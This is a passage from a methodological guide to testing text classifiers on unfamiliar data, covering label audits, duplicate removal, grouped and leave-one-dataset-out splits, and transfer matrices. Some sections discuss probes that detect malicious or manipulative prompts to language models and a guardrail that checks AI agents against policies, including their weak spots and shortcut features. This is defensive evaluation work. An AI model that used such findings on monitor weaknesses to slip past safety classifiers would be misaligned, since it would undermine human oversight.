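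Guidelines do not always describe the labels accurately, so the company should also relabel a random sample. If 20 of 200 labels disagree with the company's rule, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 7% and 15%. As with the wrong labels in RVL-CDIP, even a classifier that followed the rule perfectly would lose that much accuracy.

Reading the texts can reveal worse problems. Volf and Simko (2025) gathered twelve datasets of texts labelled by political leaning for *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, and treated all twelve as political. However, the best available detector of political texts classified only 33% of the articles in one news dataset as political. They read the articles it had rejected and found that most were not about politics. They kept the dataset, which was large and had a label for the centre, but removed the articles that the detector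 had rejected most confidently.

They also had to make the classes match. Two of the datasets had five classes, which they reduced to left, centre and right by merging the extreme and moderate positions on each side. Five others had no centre class. Guessing gives about 33% on balanced data with three classes and 50% with two, so scores on the two kinds of dataset are not directly comparable.

A prompted classifier's labelling rule is part of its prompt, so a company that tests with a dataset's own definition and launches with another has tested a different classifier from the one it launches. Melis and colleagues gave three language models different definitions of hate speech and tested them on three datasets. The definition affected the scores, but not consistently. More detailed definitions sometimes reduced missed hate speech and sometimes mainly reduced false alarms.

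### Whose texts are in the dataset

Datasets also differ in whose texts their collectors could label easily. By 2013 several papers had reported accuracies above 90% at telling Republicans from Democrats on Twitter. These papers tested on politicians, people who had registered in political directories and people who gave their affiliation in their profiles. To see how much the choice of users mattered, Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, built three sets: 397 politicians, 1,837 people who declared a side in their profiles, and 262 ordinary users who sometimes mentioned politics. They trained and tested a standard classifier of the time on every combination of these sets.

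| Trained on | Tested on politicians | Declared partisans | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 91% | 72% | 66% |
| Declared partisans | 62% | 84% | 69% |
| Ordinary users | 54% | 57% | 68% |

The classifier trained on politicians scored 66% on ordinary users, only six points better than always answering "Democrat", since 60% of those users were Democrats. Training on ordinary users instead raised the score by just two points, so most of the fall from 91% on politicians probably comes from harder texts rather than failed transfer. The paper's introduction gives 11% for the same test, which does not match its results table.

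The ordinary users took far more work to find than the politicians. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 users in the United States whose profiles mentioned no party. Five crowd workers judged each of 1,500 of these users from up to ten of the user's tweets, and a user stayed in the set only if at least three workers agreed on the party. The researchers picked the tweets using hashtags that politicians of both parties used about equally. Using partisan hashtags would have been easier, but it would have selected the users whom a hashtag-based classifier gets right. The final set contains only about 3% of the original 10,000. Most of the others said too little about politics for anyone to label them, and nobody knows how accurate a classifier would be on them.

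Later researchers found other ways to get labels. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues used a survey to ask Twitter users to place themselves on a seven-point scale, so their data also included moderate and neutral people.

Datasets used to test language models can still overrepresent people who are easy to classify. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, prompted GPT-4o to guess whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats. For single texts, F1 was 0.62. When they combined the model's most confident answers for each user, F1 reached 0.80, even on texts from communities that were not about politics. But the users came from two partisan communities, and the researchers picked people whose comments were popular there. Five human annotators who read samples of the comments classified 92% of the users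 correctly by majority vote. The 0.80 therefore applies to committed partisans, and F1 could be a good deal lower for the general public.

### The BOSS selection protocol

Many researchers have used whichever datasets were well known. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, instead proposed a fixed procedure for choosing them and used it to build BOSS, a benchmark with one training dataset and three out-of-domain test sets for each of five tasks. The models they tested are now old, but the procedure is still useful to examine because they published results for the datasets they rejected as well as those they chose.

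For sentiment analysis, they found seven candidate datasets. The training dataset had to be large and varied, so they chose a collection of Amazon reviews covering 29 kinds of product. They ruled out datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples per class or without a neutral class.

The test sets had to come from different sources and resemble the training data as little as possible. To measure resemblance, the researchers used a neural network, SimCSE, that turns each text x into a vector e(x). They averaged the vectors over each dataset and took the cosine of the angle between the averages:

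$$c_A = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} e(x) \qquad \text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{c_A \cdot c_B}{\lVert c_A \rVert \, \lVert c_B \rVert}$$

Finally, they trained a T5-large model on the Amazon reviews, tested it on every candidate dataset, and favored those on which its accuracy fell most.

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Average words | Similarity to Amazon (%) | Accuracy (%) | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
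| Amazon | Product reviews | 3 | 55 | 100 | 90.9 | For training |
| DSC | Product reviews | 2 | 130 | 86.0 | 95.6 | No |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 2 | 229 | 36.7 | 92.7 | No |
| Yelp | Reviews on Yelp | 3 | 132 | 49.2 | 89.3 | No |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 3 | 19 | 33.7 | 75.2 | Yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 20 | 24.7 | 49.9 | Yes |
| DynaSent | Sentences selected or written to be hard | 3 | 14 | 57.3 | 47.4 | Yes |

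A team that tested only on IMDb would have concluded that the model transfers to new domains without loss. The model scored higher on IMDb than on Amazon, and higher still on DSC, probably in part because IMDb and DSC have no neutral class.

Measured similarity is a weak guide to these results. The model did far better on IMDb than on DynaSent, although DynaSent is more similar to Amazon than IMDb is. DynaSent and Yelp have a similarity of 89.0, one of the highest of any pair, yet the model's accuracy on them differs by 42 points. An average vector mostly reflects what the texts are about, so long reviews and short, difficult sentences on the same subjects can have nearly the same vector. Text length is a better guide here. The model scored at least 89% on the three unfamiliar datasets whose texts average more than 100 words, and at most 75% on the three that average under 20. This doesn't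 prove that length is the cause, since the short sets differ in other ways too, but a company moving from news comments to game chat should test for an effect of length.

### Choosing by the size of the drop

Selecting datasets because a model does badly on them lowers its average score. T5-large averaged 57.5% on the three chosen sets, 92.5% on the three rejected ones and 75.0% on all six. Its transfer gap is therefore 33 points on the chosen sets, minus 2 points on the rejected ones and 16 points on all six.

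None of these is the expected accuracy in use. If a share $w_k$ of the texts in use resembles dataset k, and the classifier's accuracy on that dataset is $a_k$, the expected accuracy is

$$\sum_k w_k a_k$$

A service where 90% of the texts resemble the long reviews and 10% resemble the tweets could expect about 88% from this model, while one that handles only tweets could expect about 50%. The BOSS procedure doesn't account for how common each kind of text is in use, so its average is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

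That was reasonable for Yuan and colleagues, who wanted a benchmark hard enough to stay useful as models improved. A worst case is also worth knowing when mistakes are serious or nobody can predict where a classifier will be used. But wrong labels and a mismatched labelling rule lower the score too, so a procedure that favours large drops will tend to favour datasets with those defects. The labels need checking before a large drop can be treated as evidence of poor robustness.

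Choosing test sets because one model fails on them also distorts comparisons with other models. Yuan and colleagues chose Amazon, DynaSent and SemEval because T5-large did badly on them, and their comparison left out the sets on which it had done well. GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted without examples, scored 85.6% on Amazon, 74.5% on DynaSent and 68.3% on SemEval. Partly because of such results, they recommended prompted models for out-of-domain texts. GPT-3.5 Turbo may really have been more robust, but the size of its advantage is hard to judge from these sets.

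Their toxicity data is closer to the company's case. They trained T5-large on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from a platform used by news sites, and it was 87.2% accurate on held-out comments. On the three candidate test sets that consisted of tweets, its accuracy was 85.0% (OLID), 76.0% (HSOL) and 63.8% (Implicit Hate).

All three datasets consist of tweets, but they differ in how people collected and labelled them, so whether a classifier works on tweets depends on the dataset. HSOL's creators searched for tweets containing words from a list and labelled them as hateful, offensive or neither. Yuan and colleagues merged the first two labels. Implicit Hate includes many tweets that express hatred without obviously hateful words. Yuan and colleagues put it in the benchmark because it was the hardest of the three, even though HSOL was less similar to Civil Comments by their own measure.

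To decide whether to launch, the company should choose its main test sets by how well they match the description of game chat, before it sees any scores. It can add hard sets to look for weaknesses, as long as it reports their scores separately and does not average them with the rest.

### Test sets that share texts, origins or shortcuts

Datasets with different names can contain the same texts. Among the twelve political datasets, Volf and Simko found two that shared 5,132 articles, which was 80% of one and 66% of the other. Both also overlapped with a third. To find such copies, they removed everything except letters, converted the letters to lower case and compared the titles. Where there were no titles, they took up to 50 characters from the middle of one text, the part least likely to differ when two programs have copied the same web page, and searched for them in the other dataset.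 The method gives some false matches, for example when two articles quote the same politician, but it is fast enough to run on every pair of datasets.

A test dataset that shares its origin with the training data can hide a failure even when the two have no texts in common. One existing classifier that Volf and Simko tested had been trained to tell liberal from conservative statements written by GPT-4. Its F1 was 99 on that dataset, 81 on another set of GPT-4 statements, and between 43 and 58 on the ten datasets of texts written by people, where guessing would give about 50. If it had been tested only on the second GPT-4 dataset, it would have seemed fairly good at classifying political leaning. Hypothesis-only classifiers did well on new genres in MultiNLI for a similar reason.

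*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examined the problem systematically for question answering, in which a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. Earlier research had documented several shortcuts that models use for this, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. The researchers ranked a range of models trained on SQuAD, including some of the most downloaded ones, in two ways.

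The study ranked models by accuracy on a test set and by reliance on five known shortcuts. To measure reliance on a shortcut, it split SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut answers correctly and those that it does not, then calculated the relative drop in a model's accuracy from the first group to the second. It compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relation.

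| Test set | τ with the ranking by shortcut reliance | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 90% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 62% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 54% |

On two of the five out-of-domain sets, accuracy was a worse guide to shortcut reliance than accuracy on SQuAD, and on NaturalQuestions it was little better than chance at identifying which of two models relied more on shortcuts. Averaging over all five sets gave 0.76, which is lower than for TriviaQA alone. Even a high correlation does not guarantee that the highest-scoring model is the most robust. The model with the best score on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could have 23% more average reliance on shortcuts than the most robust model.

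This is partly because the datasets share shortcuts, which still work in the test. Štefánik and colleagues trained the same model separately on each dataset and measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts. When the shortcuts failed, accuracy fell by an average of about 3% after training on SQuAD, NewsQA, AdversarialQA or NaturalQuestions, and by 15% to 16% after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA produced one of the most shortcut-reliant models but was still the best test set. The researchers suspect that tests on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions mostly measure how well a model copes with their unusual formats, such as markers between sections of the passage. The comparison may also favour SQuAD somewhat, because the researchers measured shortcut reliance on SQuAD's own questions. It also covers only one task and five already known shortcuts.

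A team choosing test sets should check each candidate for the known shortcuts in its training data. For example, if nearly all the training set's news comments in capital letters are abusive, the team can count what proportion of the texts in capital letters are abusive in a candidate dataset. If the proportion is just as high, a good score on that dataset is no evidence that the classifier has learned anything better than the shortcut.

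### Whether results carry over between test sets

Researchers often test on one unfamiliar dataset and treat the result as a measure of generalisation overall. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that do well on one such dataset also do well on others. They removed the part of each score that in-distribution performance predicts, because better models tend to do better on every dataset, which would make the raw scores correlate anyway.

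They used natural language inference, with two classes, and fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo 2, with up to 32 billion parameters. At many points t during training they recorded the accuracy on the in-distribution test, $s_t$, and on each out-of-domain set d, $s_t^d$. For each set they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the out-of-domain accuracy from the in-distribution accuracy, and kept the residual, the part that the curve does not explain:

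$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t)$$

A positive residual means that the model was doing better on set d at that point than its in-distribution accuracy would suggest. The partial correlation of two test sets is the ordinary correlation between their residuals:

$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

If models have a general ability to handle unfamiliar data, separate from in-distribution performance, these correlations should be mostly positive. Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were no stronger for larger models and did not depend in any clear way on the training dataset.

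The plain accuracies of the largest model in each family, after fine-tuning on SNLI, show how this can affect a comparison. Guessing gives 50%.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MultiNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

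OPT was 16 points better than OLMo 2 on SciTail but 20 points worse on PAWS, so a researcher who used only one of these datasets would have missed the reversal. Testing OPT only on MultiNLI would have revealed a transfer gap of 10 points, but not that OPT performed no better than chance on PAWS.

One limit of the study is that its models had at most 128 training examples, far fewer than most classifiers get, and scores can fluctuate a lot with so few. Its correlations also concern changes during training rather than differences between finished classifiers. Štefánik and colleagues did compare finished models, which ranked similarly by shortcut reliance on several of their test sets. But they did not remove the effect of in-distribution performance, which by itself gave a correlation of 0.70. The two results are compatible if much of the agreement between test sets comes from overall quality,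 which an in-distribution test already measures, and the rest is particular to each set.

### How many test sets, and which

Neither study gives a number, but a simple argument shows what a handful of sets can support. Suppose a team has tested on n domains, and that these and the next domain are all random draws from the same population of domains. Each of the n + 1 is then equally likely to be the one with the lowest score, so the chance that the next domain turns out worse than everything tested is

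$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

If the test sets and the data the classifier meets in use were random draws from the same population of datasets, the chance of the classifier scoring lower in use than on its worst test set would be 50% with one test set, 25% with three, and 5% with nineteen. Real test sets are not random draws, and a team that has picked convenient ones should expect a higher chance.

The spread in accuracy between datasets also matters. Yuan and colleagues' toxicity classifier had accuracies of 63.8%, 68.8%, 74.4%, 76.0%, 80.4% and 85.0% on six unfamiliar datasets, excluding a set of deliberately altered comments. The mean is 74.7% and the standard deviation is 7.7 points. If accuracies across domains follow a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the next domain runs from about 53% to 96%. Six datasets are enough to show that the classifier loses accuracy outside Civil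 Comments, but too few to predict its accuracy on a particular new source with much precision.

A general claim that a classifier "works on unfamiliar text" thus needs far more datasets than most teams can find, but a claim about one known use needs fewer if they closely match that use. The company knows that its classifier will be used on game chat, so a labelled sample of that chat is a better test than any number of public datasets. The sample should cover several weeks and every game where the classifier will be used.

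Beyond that sample, the list of shifts determines the number. The company could reasonably use four more sets:

- News comments from a website that supplied no training data, which change the source but little else.
- The shortest comments from the original websites, which mainly change the length.
- Chat from another game, such as the *Dota 2* messages that Weld and colleagues labelled, after matching the labels. A classifier that passes on its own game and fails here may need a new test for every game the company adds.
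- Lines in which the suspected shortcuts give the wrong answer, such as friendly swearing between teammates and insults without any swear words. HANS does the same job for natural language inference.

If the budget covers only one of these, the best choice is the shift the team is least sure about and that affects the most messages. For this company that is probably length, and the set takes little work to build because the comments already have labels. The team only has to keep them out of training, but it can easily get this wrong by splitting comments from the same discussion between the training and test sets.

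## Holding out whole sources, topics and time periods

Comments in one discussion share a topic, quote one another and often come from the same few people. If a random split puts half of a discussion in the training set and half in the test set, a classifier can score well by memorizing details of that discussion. To avoid this, developers decide what should be new in the test, such as the discussion, author, website or month. They then group the data by it and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set.

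*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early handwriting contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, in which Census workers wrote the training samples and high-school students wrote the official test samples. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out samples from Census workers did much worse on the students' writing. Yann LeCun later rearranged the data to make MNIST, a well-known benchmark. He kept each writer on one side of the split, which made the test stricter, but he also mixed the two populations, which made it easier because it no longer measured whether a system trained on Census workers' writing could read students' writing.

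| Split | New in the test | Still shared with the training data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By discussion or author | Conversations or people | Website, period, labelling rule | Fewer independent groups to test on |
| Leave-one-topic-out | A subject | Publishers, house style, labelling rule | Topic labels, and class proportions that change with the topic |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | A dataset with its collection and labelling | Anything the datasets have in common | One training run per dataset |
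| By date | Everything after a cut-off | Website, often the labelling team | The newest texts are unavailable for training |
| Full train-on-one, test-on-another matrix | Every dataset but one | Anything the two datasets have in common | Each classifier trains on much less data |

Groups can overlap. An author who comments in fifty discussions links them all, so a split that separates both authors and discussions may leave one very large group. The team can instead choose the test discussions first and then remove from the training set everything their participants wrote elsewhere, though this makes the training set smaller.

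### Removing copies first

With any of these splits, duplicates can put the same text in both the training and test sets. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular fake-news dataset of about 45,000 articles and found 6,251 duplicates. After an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training set. Like Volf and Simko, Verma compared only the letters in each text, ignoring case, and kept one copy of each text before splitting. Removing duplicates within each set after the split would leave the copies that the two sets share.

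That method finds only exact copies. To find near-copies, a team can compare the texts' vectors or search for long runs of shared words, then read some of the pairs close to the cut-off. If two copies have different labels, the sources may have different labelling rules.

Holding out a whole dataset does not remove copies of its texts from the others. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found 10.5% exact duplicates across a collection of datasets, all of them harmless prompts that occurred in more than one harmless-only dataset. When one of those datasets is the test set, the copies in the others are still in training, so the classifier's score on it may be too high, although Fomin writes that leave-one-dataset-out eliminates this leakage.

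Short texts need different treatment. Thousands of lines of game chat are just "gg", for "good game", and players will keep typing it after launch. Deleting every repeated line would leave a test set of unusual messages. The company should keep such lines in the test and also report the score on lines that do not appear in the training data.

### Leave-one-dataset-out

With K datasets, the procedure is:

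1. Merge datasets that share an origin, and remove copies.
2. Set one dataset aside. Divide the rest, in groups, into training, validation and in-distribution test parts.
3. Train the classifier and make every remaining choice, including the threshold, using only the training and validation parts.
4. Test it on the in-distribution part and on the dataset set aside. The difference is the transfer gap for that dataset.
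5. Repeat until every dataset has been the one set aside.

If $f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}$ is the classifier trained on everything except dataset $D_i$, the procedure gives K scores:

$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}, D_i)$$

Developers normally launch a classifier trained on all the datasets, rather than one of these K classifiers. The scores estimate how well a classifier trained by the same procedure would perform on another dataset of roughly the same kind.

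When whole datasets are held out, the choice of test texts no longer depends on a random draw, but the datasets still differ in difficulty and base rate. In an extreme case from *Beyond the Fold* (2026), which applies the procedure to facial expressions, one facial movement occurs in 20.3% of one dataset and 2.2% of another. That difference alone makes precision and F1 incomparable between the two.

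### Fomin's test on 18 datasets

Fomin applied leave-one-dataset-out testing to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, meaning requests for harmful content and attempts to manipulate a language model. The 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two datasets used the same set-up, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17.

Fomin's classifiers were probes, logistic regressions trained on a language model's internal state at the last token of the user's message in each prompt. The comparison was five-fold cross-validation, which divides all the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four.

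| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

In cross-validation with Llama, a malicious prompt scored below a harmless one in 4 of every 1,000 random pairs. On datasets left out of training, this happened in 88 of every 1,000. Cross-validation also made the four models look almost equally good, although the Qwen models did clearly worse on the left-out datasets.

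Six of the datasets have official test sets. For these, Fomin compared accuracy on the official test set, after training on the same dataset, with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Same dataset in training | Whole dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
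| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so small gaps between them are weak evidence of a real difference. Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The four large gaps are too big for sampling error to explain.

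Accuracy across the 17 held-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6% and averaged 80.6%. It also depended on the language model. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the prompts in one all-malicious dataset, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. A team that changes the language model its probe runs on therefore has to repeat the whole test.

Fomin calculated the AUROCs from the pooled predictions for all the held-out datasets, so they compare malicious prompts scored by one classifier with harmless prompts scored by another. This can lower the AUROCs if the classifiers' scores are scaled differently. But Fomin also chose which layer of each language model to read by its accuracy on held-out datasets. For Llama, average accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the seven options tried, so this choice could make the results somewhat too good.

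### Datasets that contain only one class

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. In these 11, anything that identifies the dataset also identifies the label. The dataset sizes and class shares imply that a rule giving every prompt its dataset's more common label would be right about 90% of the time, but the rule would have no way to label prompts from a new dataset.

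Fomin tested how easy the datasets are to recognise by training a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using Llama's internal states directly, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an internal state as a long list of mostly zero values, each meant to stand for one concept.

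That accuracy does not show that the probe for malicious prompts uses information about which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin looked for the 16 directions in the internal states that best identify the dataset, and found that they contain 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random directions. So the probe overlaps somewhat with these directions, but most of its weight vector lies outside them.

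Datasets with only one class make the problem worse but do not account for all of it. Half of the examples in Jayavibhav are malicious, and it has the largest gap in the table. Across five datasets that mix both classes, the average accuracy gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out was 12.5 points. Knowing which of these datasets an example came from does little to predict its label, so the probe must also rely on something else that it loses on a held-out dataset, such as features that predict the label within only one dataset.

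The company can avoid the simplest version of this problem by collecting both abusive and harmless comments from every website. If one site supplied only comments its moderators had deleted and another supplied only published ones, a classifier could predict the labels from the sites' formatting.

### Coefficient retention

Fomin also used the repeated training runs to look for shortcuts. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's coefficient retention is

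$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, and weights of 1.9, 2.2 and 0.2 when the classifier is trained without each of three datasets in turn. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 1.1 and 0.1, so the feature's retention is the lowest of these, 0.1. Nearly all of its weight depended on the third dataset. A retention near 1 means no single dataset was essential, and a negative ratio means the feature began to count towards the opposite label.

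Fomin examined the 50 sparse-autoencoder features with the largest weights and called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this definition, 28% of the features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The share depends a good deal on the cut-off, and for Llama it would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a simple check of how well each feature separates the classes would not have caught them.

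Low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of abuse, a feature that correctly detects it will lose its weight when that dataset is held out. Two features that carry the same information can also trade weight between training runs. Retention is the minimum over all the datasets, so adding datasets can lower it through noise alone but never raise it.

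Deleting Llama's 14 shortcut features changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information, and does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

Fomin gives other limits of leave-one-dataset-out testing. It does not measure how well a classifier resists deliberate evasion. It also treats each dataset as a domain. If the datasets were built in similar ways, it understates the likely drop in performance in use, and if they do not resemble the texts in use, it can overstate or understate that drop. It also requires one training run per dataset, which takes minutes for a logistic regression but may be impractical for a large fine-tuned model.

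Fomin also held out whole categories of prompts instead of single datasets, which shows how similar datasets in training affect accuracy. For the two datasets of direct harmful requests, accuracy was 71.1% when one remained in training and 44.6% when both were held out. Accuracy changed much less for other categories. If the company has two datasets of chat from the same game, it should hold them out together.

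### When holding out a domain costs two or three points

Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*. Their classifier reads a policy and a written record of an AI agent's actions on a website, then decides whether the agent broke the policy. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on records from four kinds of website and tested it on a fifth, holding out each of the five kinds in turn.

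| Website held out | Accuracy on the other four | Accuracy on the one held out |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| Map | 93.6% | 90.2% |
| Reddit | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Shopping | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| Shopping administration | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Average | 93.3% | 90.8% |

Wen and colleagues take the small gap as evidence that the classifier does not rely on artefacts of the data. It is good evidence against reliance on artefacts specific to one website, but the same process produced the data for all five domains. One agent produced all the records, one program converted them into numbered steps, GPT-4o drafted the policies, and a single language model labelled most of the pairs after people had labelled a sample. A shortcut from any of those stages would work just as well on the held-out website, just as shortcuts based on the workers' habits still worked in the new genres of MultiNLI.

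One possible shortcut comes from the pairs the researchers added as examples without a violation, by matching records with randomly chosen policies from the same kind of website. A classifier could label many of these pairs correctly by detecting that the policy has little relation to the record. That would not help a company whose policies all concern the actions its agent takes.

Some of the transfer is probably real. Wen and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4 with the same task, and they scored 90.5% and 89.8% with no training on these data, so a model can reach about 90% without learning the dataset's peculiarities. The small model scored 69.0% before fine-tuning, and its input includes the policy, so it may have learned a general skill of comparing a rule with a list of actions.

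The benchmark's labels came from a model, which adds some doubt. People who relabelled 287 pairs agreed with the benchmark on 89.8% of them, while the fine-tuned classifier agreed with it on 93.3% in the domains it had trained on. The classifier may have learned some patterns particular to the labelling model, but 287 pairs are too few to conclude much from the difference.

The researchers also split the data by record, keeping all pairs from the same record together. The study's 59,997 pairs come from only 733 records, about 82 per record, so a random split of the pairs would have put nearly every test record in the training set too.

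The contrast with Fomin suggests that building datasets by the same process can make transfer look easy, but the studies also differ in their tasks and classifiers. A better test of the compliance classifier would use records from another agent, with human-written policies and human-assigned labels. An easier check would be to train a classifier on the policies alone, like the hypothesis-only classifiers for natural language inference.

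### New topics and new publishers

In a fake-news audit, Verma tested several splits of the same data. All the real articles came from one newswire and all the fake ones from other outlets, so a classifier can tell them apart by house style. Verma first removed the duplicates, the newswire's name and a subject field that was enough to reveal the label. F1 fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%, because the articles still differed in style throughout the text.

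Verma then trained on some topics and tested on others. A linear classifier's F1 fell from 99.1% to 80.7%. But the new topics had a different share of fake articles, and when Verma resampled them to restore the original share, F1 was 94.3%. About 14 points of the 18-point drop therefore came from the change in class proportions. Average precision, a measure over all thresholds, fell by 5.2 points, so the classifier had also become somewhat worse at separating the classes.

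A fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, did better than the linear classifier on a random split, with an F1 of 99.9%. On the new topics, its average precision fell by 12.9 points, and its F1 was 68.9% even with the original class proportions.

Splitting the same articles by date barely reduced performance. When Verma tested the classifiers on LIAR, a separate dataset of short political claims, their AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. In the topic and date splits, the training and test articles shared the newswire's style, which LIAR's texts lack. LIAR's texts are also much shorter, and its labels come from fact-checkers' judgements of single claims, so style may not be the only reason for the low scores. A team that had tried only the date split would have concluded that its classifier was ready for new texts.

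### New authors and text generators

For classifiers that detect AI-written text, the language model that wrote a text is the equivalent of its author. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) held out text domains and families of language models, first separately and then together. Their data covers ten text domains and 30 language models in seven families. Their classifier uses 284 measurable features of a text, such as the variety of its vocabulary.

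| New in the test | F1 with the same kind of text in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Text domain | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| Family of language models | 74.1% | 62.4% |
| Both | 78.7% | 60.2% |

The rows use different training and test sets, so the decline within each row is more informative than a comparison between rows. The results also vary a lot around the averages. Holding out the Eleuther family lowered the score by 35 points, while the score for OpenAI's models rose by 5.5.

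That rise is possible because the classifiers in the first column were trained only on the domain or family in question, while those in the second were trained on all the others, a larger and more varied collection. The first column is therefore a target-trained reference, and the difference between the columns measures what developers lose, or occasionally gain, by having no data from the new source, rather than the transfer gap.

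Holding out two things at once, such as a source and a time period, is closer to many real uses, including the company's. But if performance drops, this test cannot show which change caused it, and neither can the sample of the game's own chat.

### The full matrix

In a full matrix, developers train one classifier on each dataset and test each classifier on all of the datasets. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports a full matrix for three datasets of safe and unsafe prompts. The scores, out of 100, are for an ordinary encoder with 304 million weights.

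| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 87.4 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.5 | 87.1 | 59.3 |
| ToxicChat | 75.8 | 66.3 | 74.5 |

The classifier trained on AEGIS 2.0 scores 26 points lower on ToxicChat than on its own test set. The last column shows that ToxicChat is also harder, since even a classifier trained on it scores only 74.5 on its test set. About 13 of the 26 points match that difference in difficulty, and the classifier loses the other 13 because it wasn't trained on ToxicChat. Leave-one-dataset-out testing alone does not allow this comparison, because it includes no classifier trained on the held-out dataset.

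How well a classifier transfers between two datasets also depends on which one it was trained on. A classifier trained on WildGuardMix scores 6 points lower on AEGIS 2.0 than one trained on AEGIS 2.0 itself, while the gap in the reverse direction is 10 points. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports a much stronger asymmetry between two benchmarks for AI-written text. A transfer score in one direction therefore doesn't measure how similar two datasets are.

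A matrix for K datasets needs K training runs, the same number as leave-one-dataset-out, and K² tests. Each classifier learns from a single dataset, so the results are weaker evidence about a product trained on all of them. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) builds separate matrices for domains, tasks and text generators, which separates their effects, but it uses the test labels to choose a new threshold for every cell. Its results show what a well-chosen threshold could achieve, and a classifier launched with a fixed one could do much worse.

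### Splitting by date

To split by date, developers sort the texts by date of writing and choose a cut-off. They test on the texts written after it, validate on the last period before it, and train on everything earlier. If they usually launch a classifier three months after collecting its data, they should leave the same gap between the training and test texts.

One cut-off may happen to fall just before an election or a major update to a game, so it is better to repeat the test with several. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, divide the timeline into periods and train a classifier $f_i$ on everything up to period i. $M_{ij}$ is its score on period j, always on texts kept out of training. They measure decay as the average score on the latest training period minus the average score on later periods:

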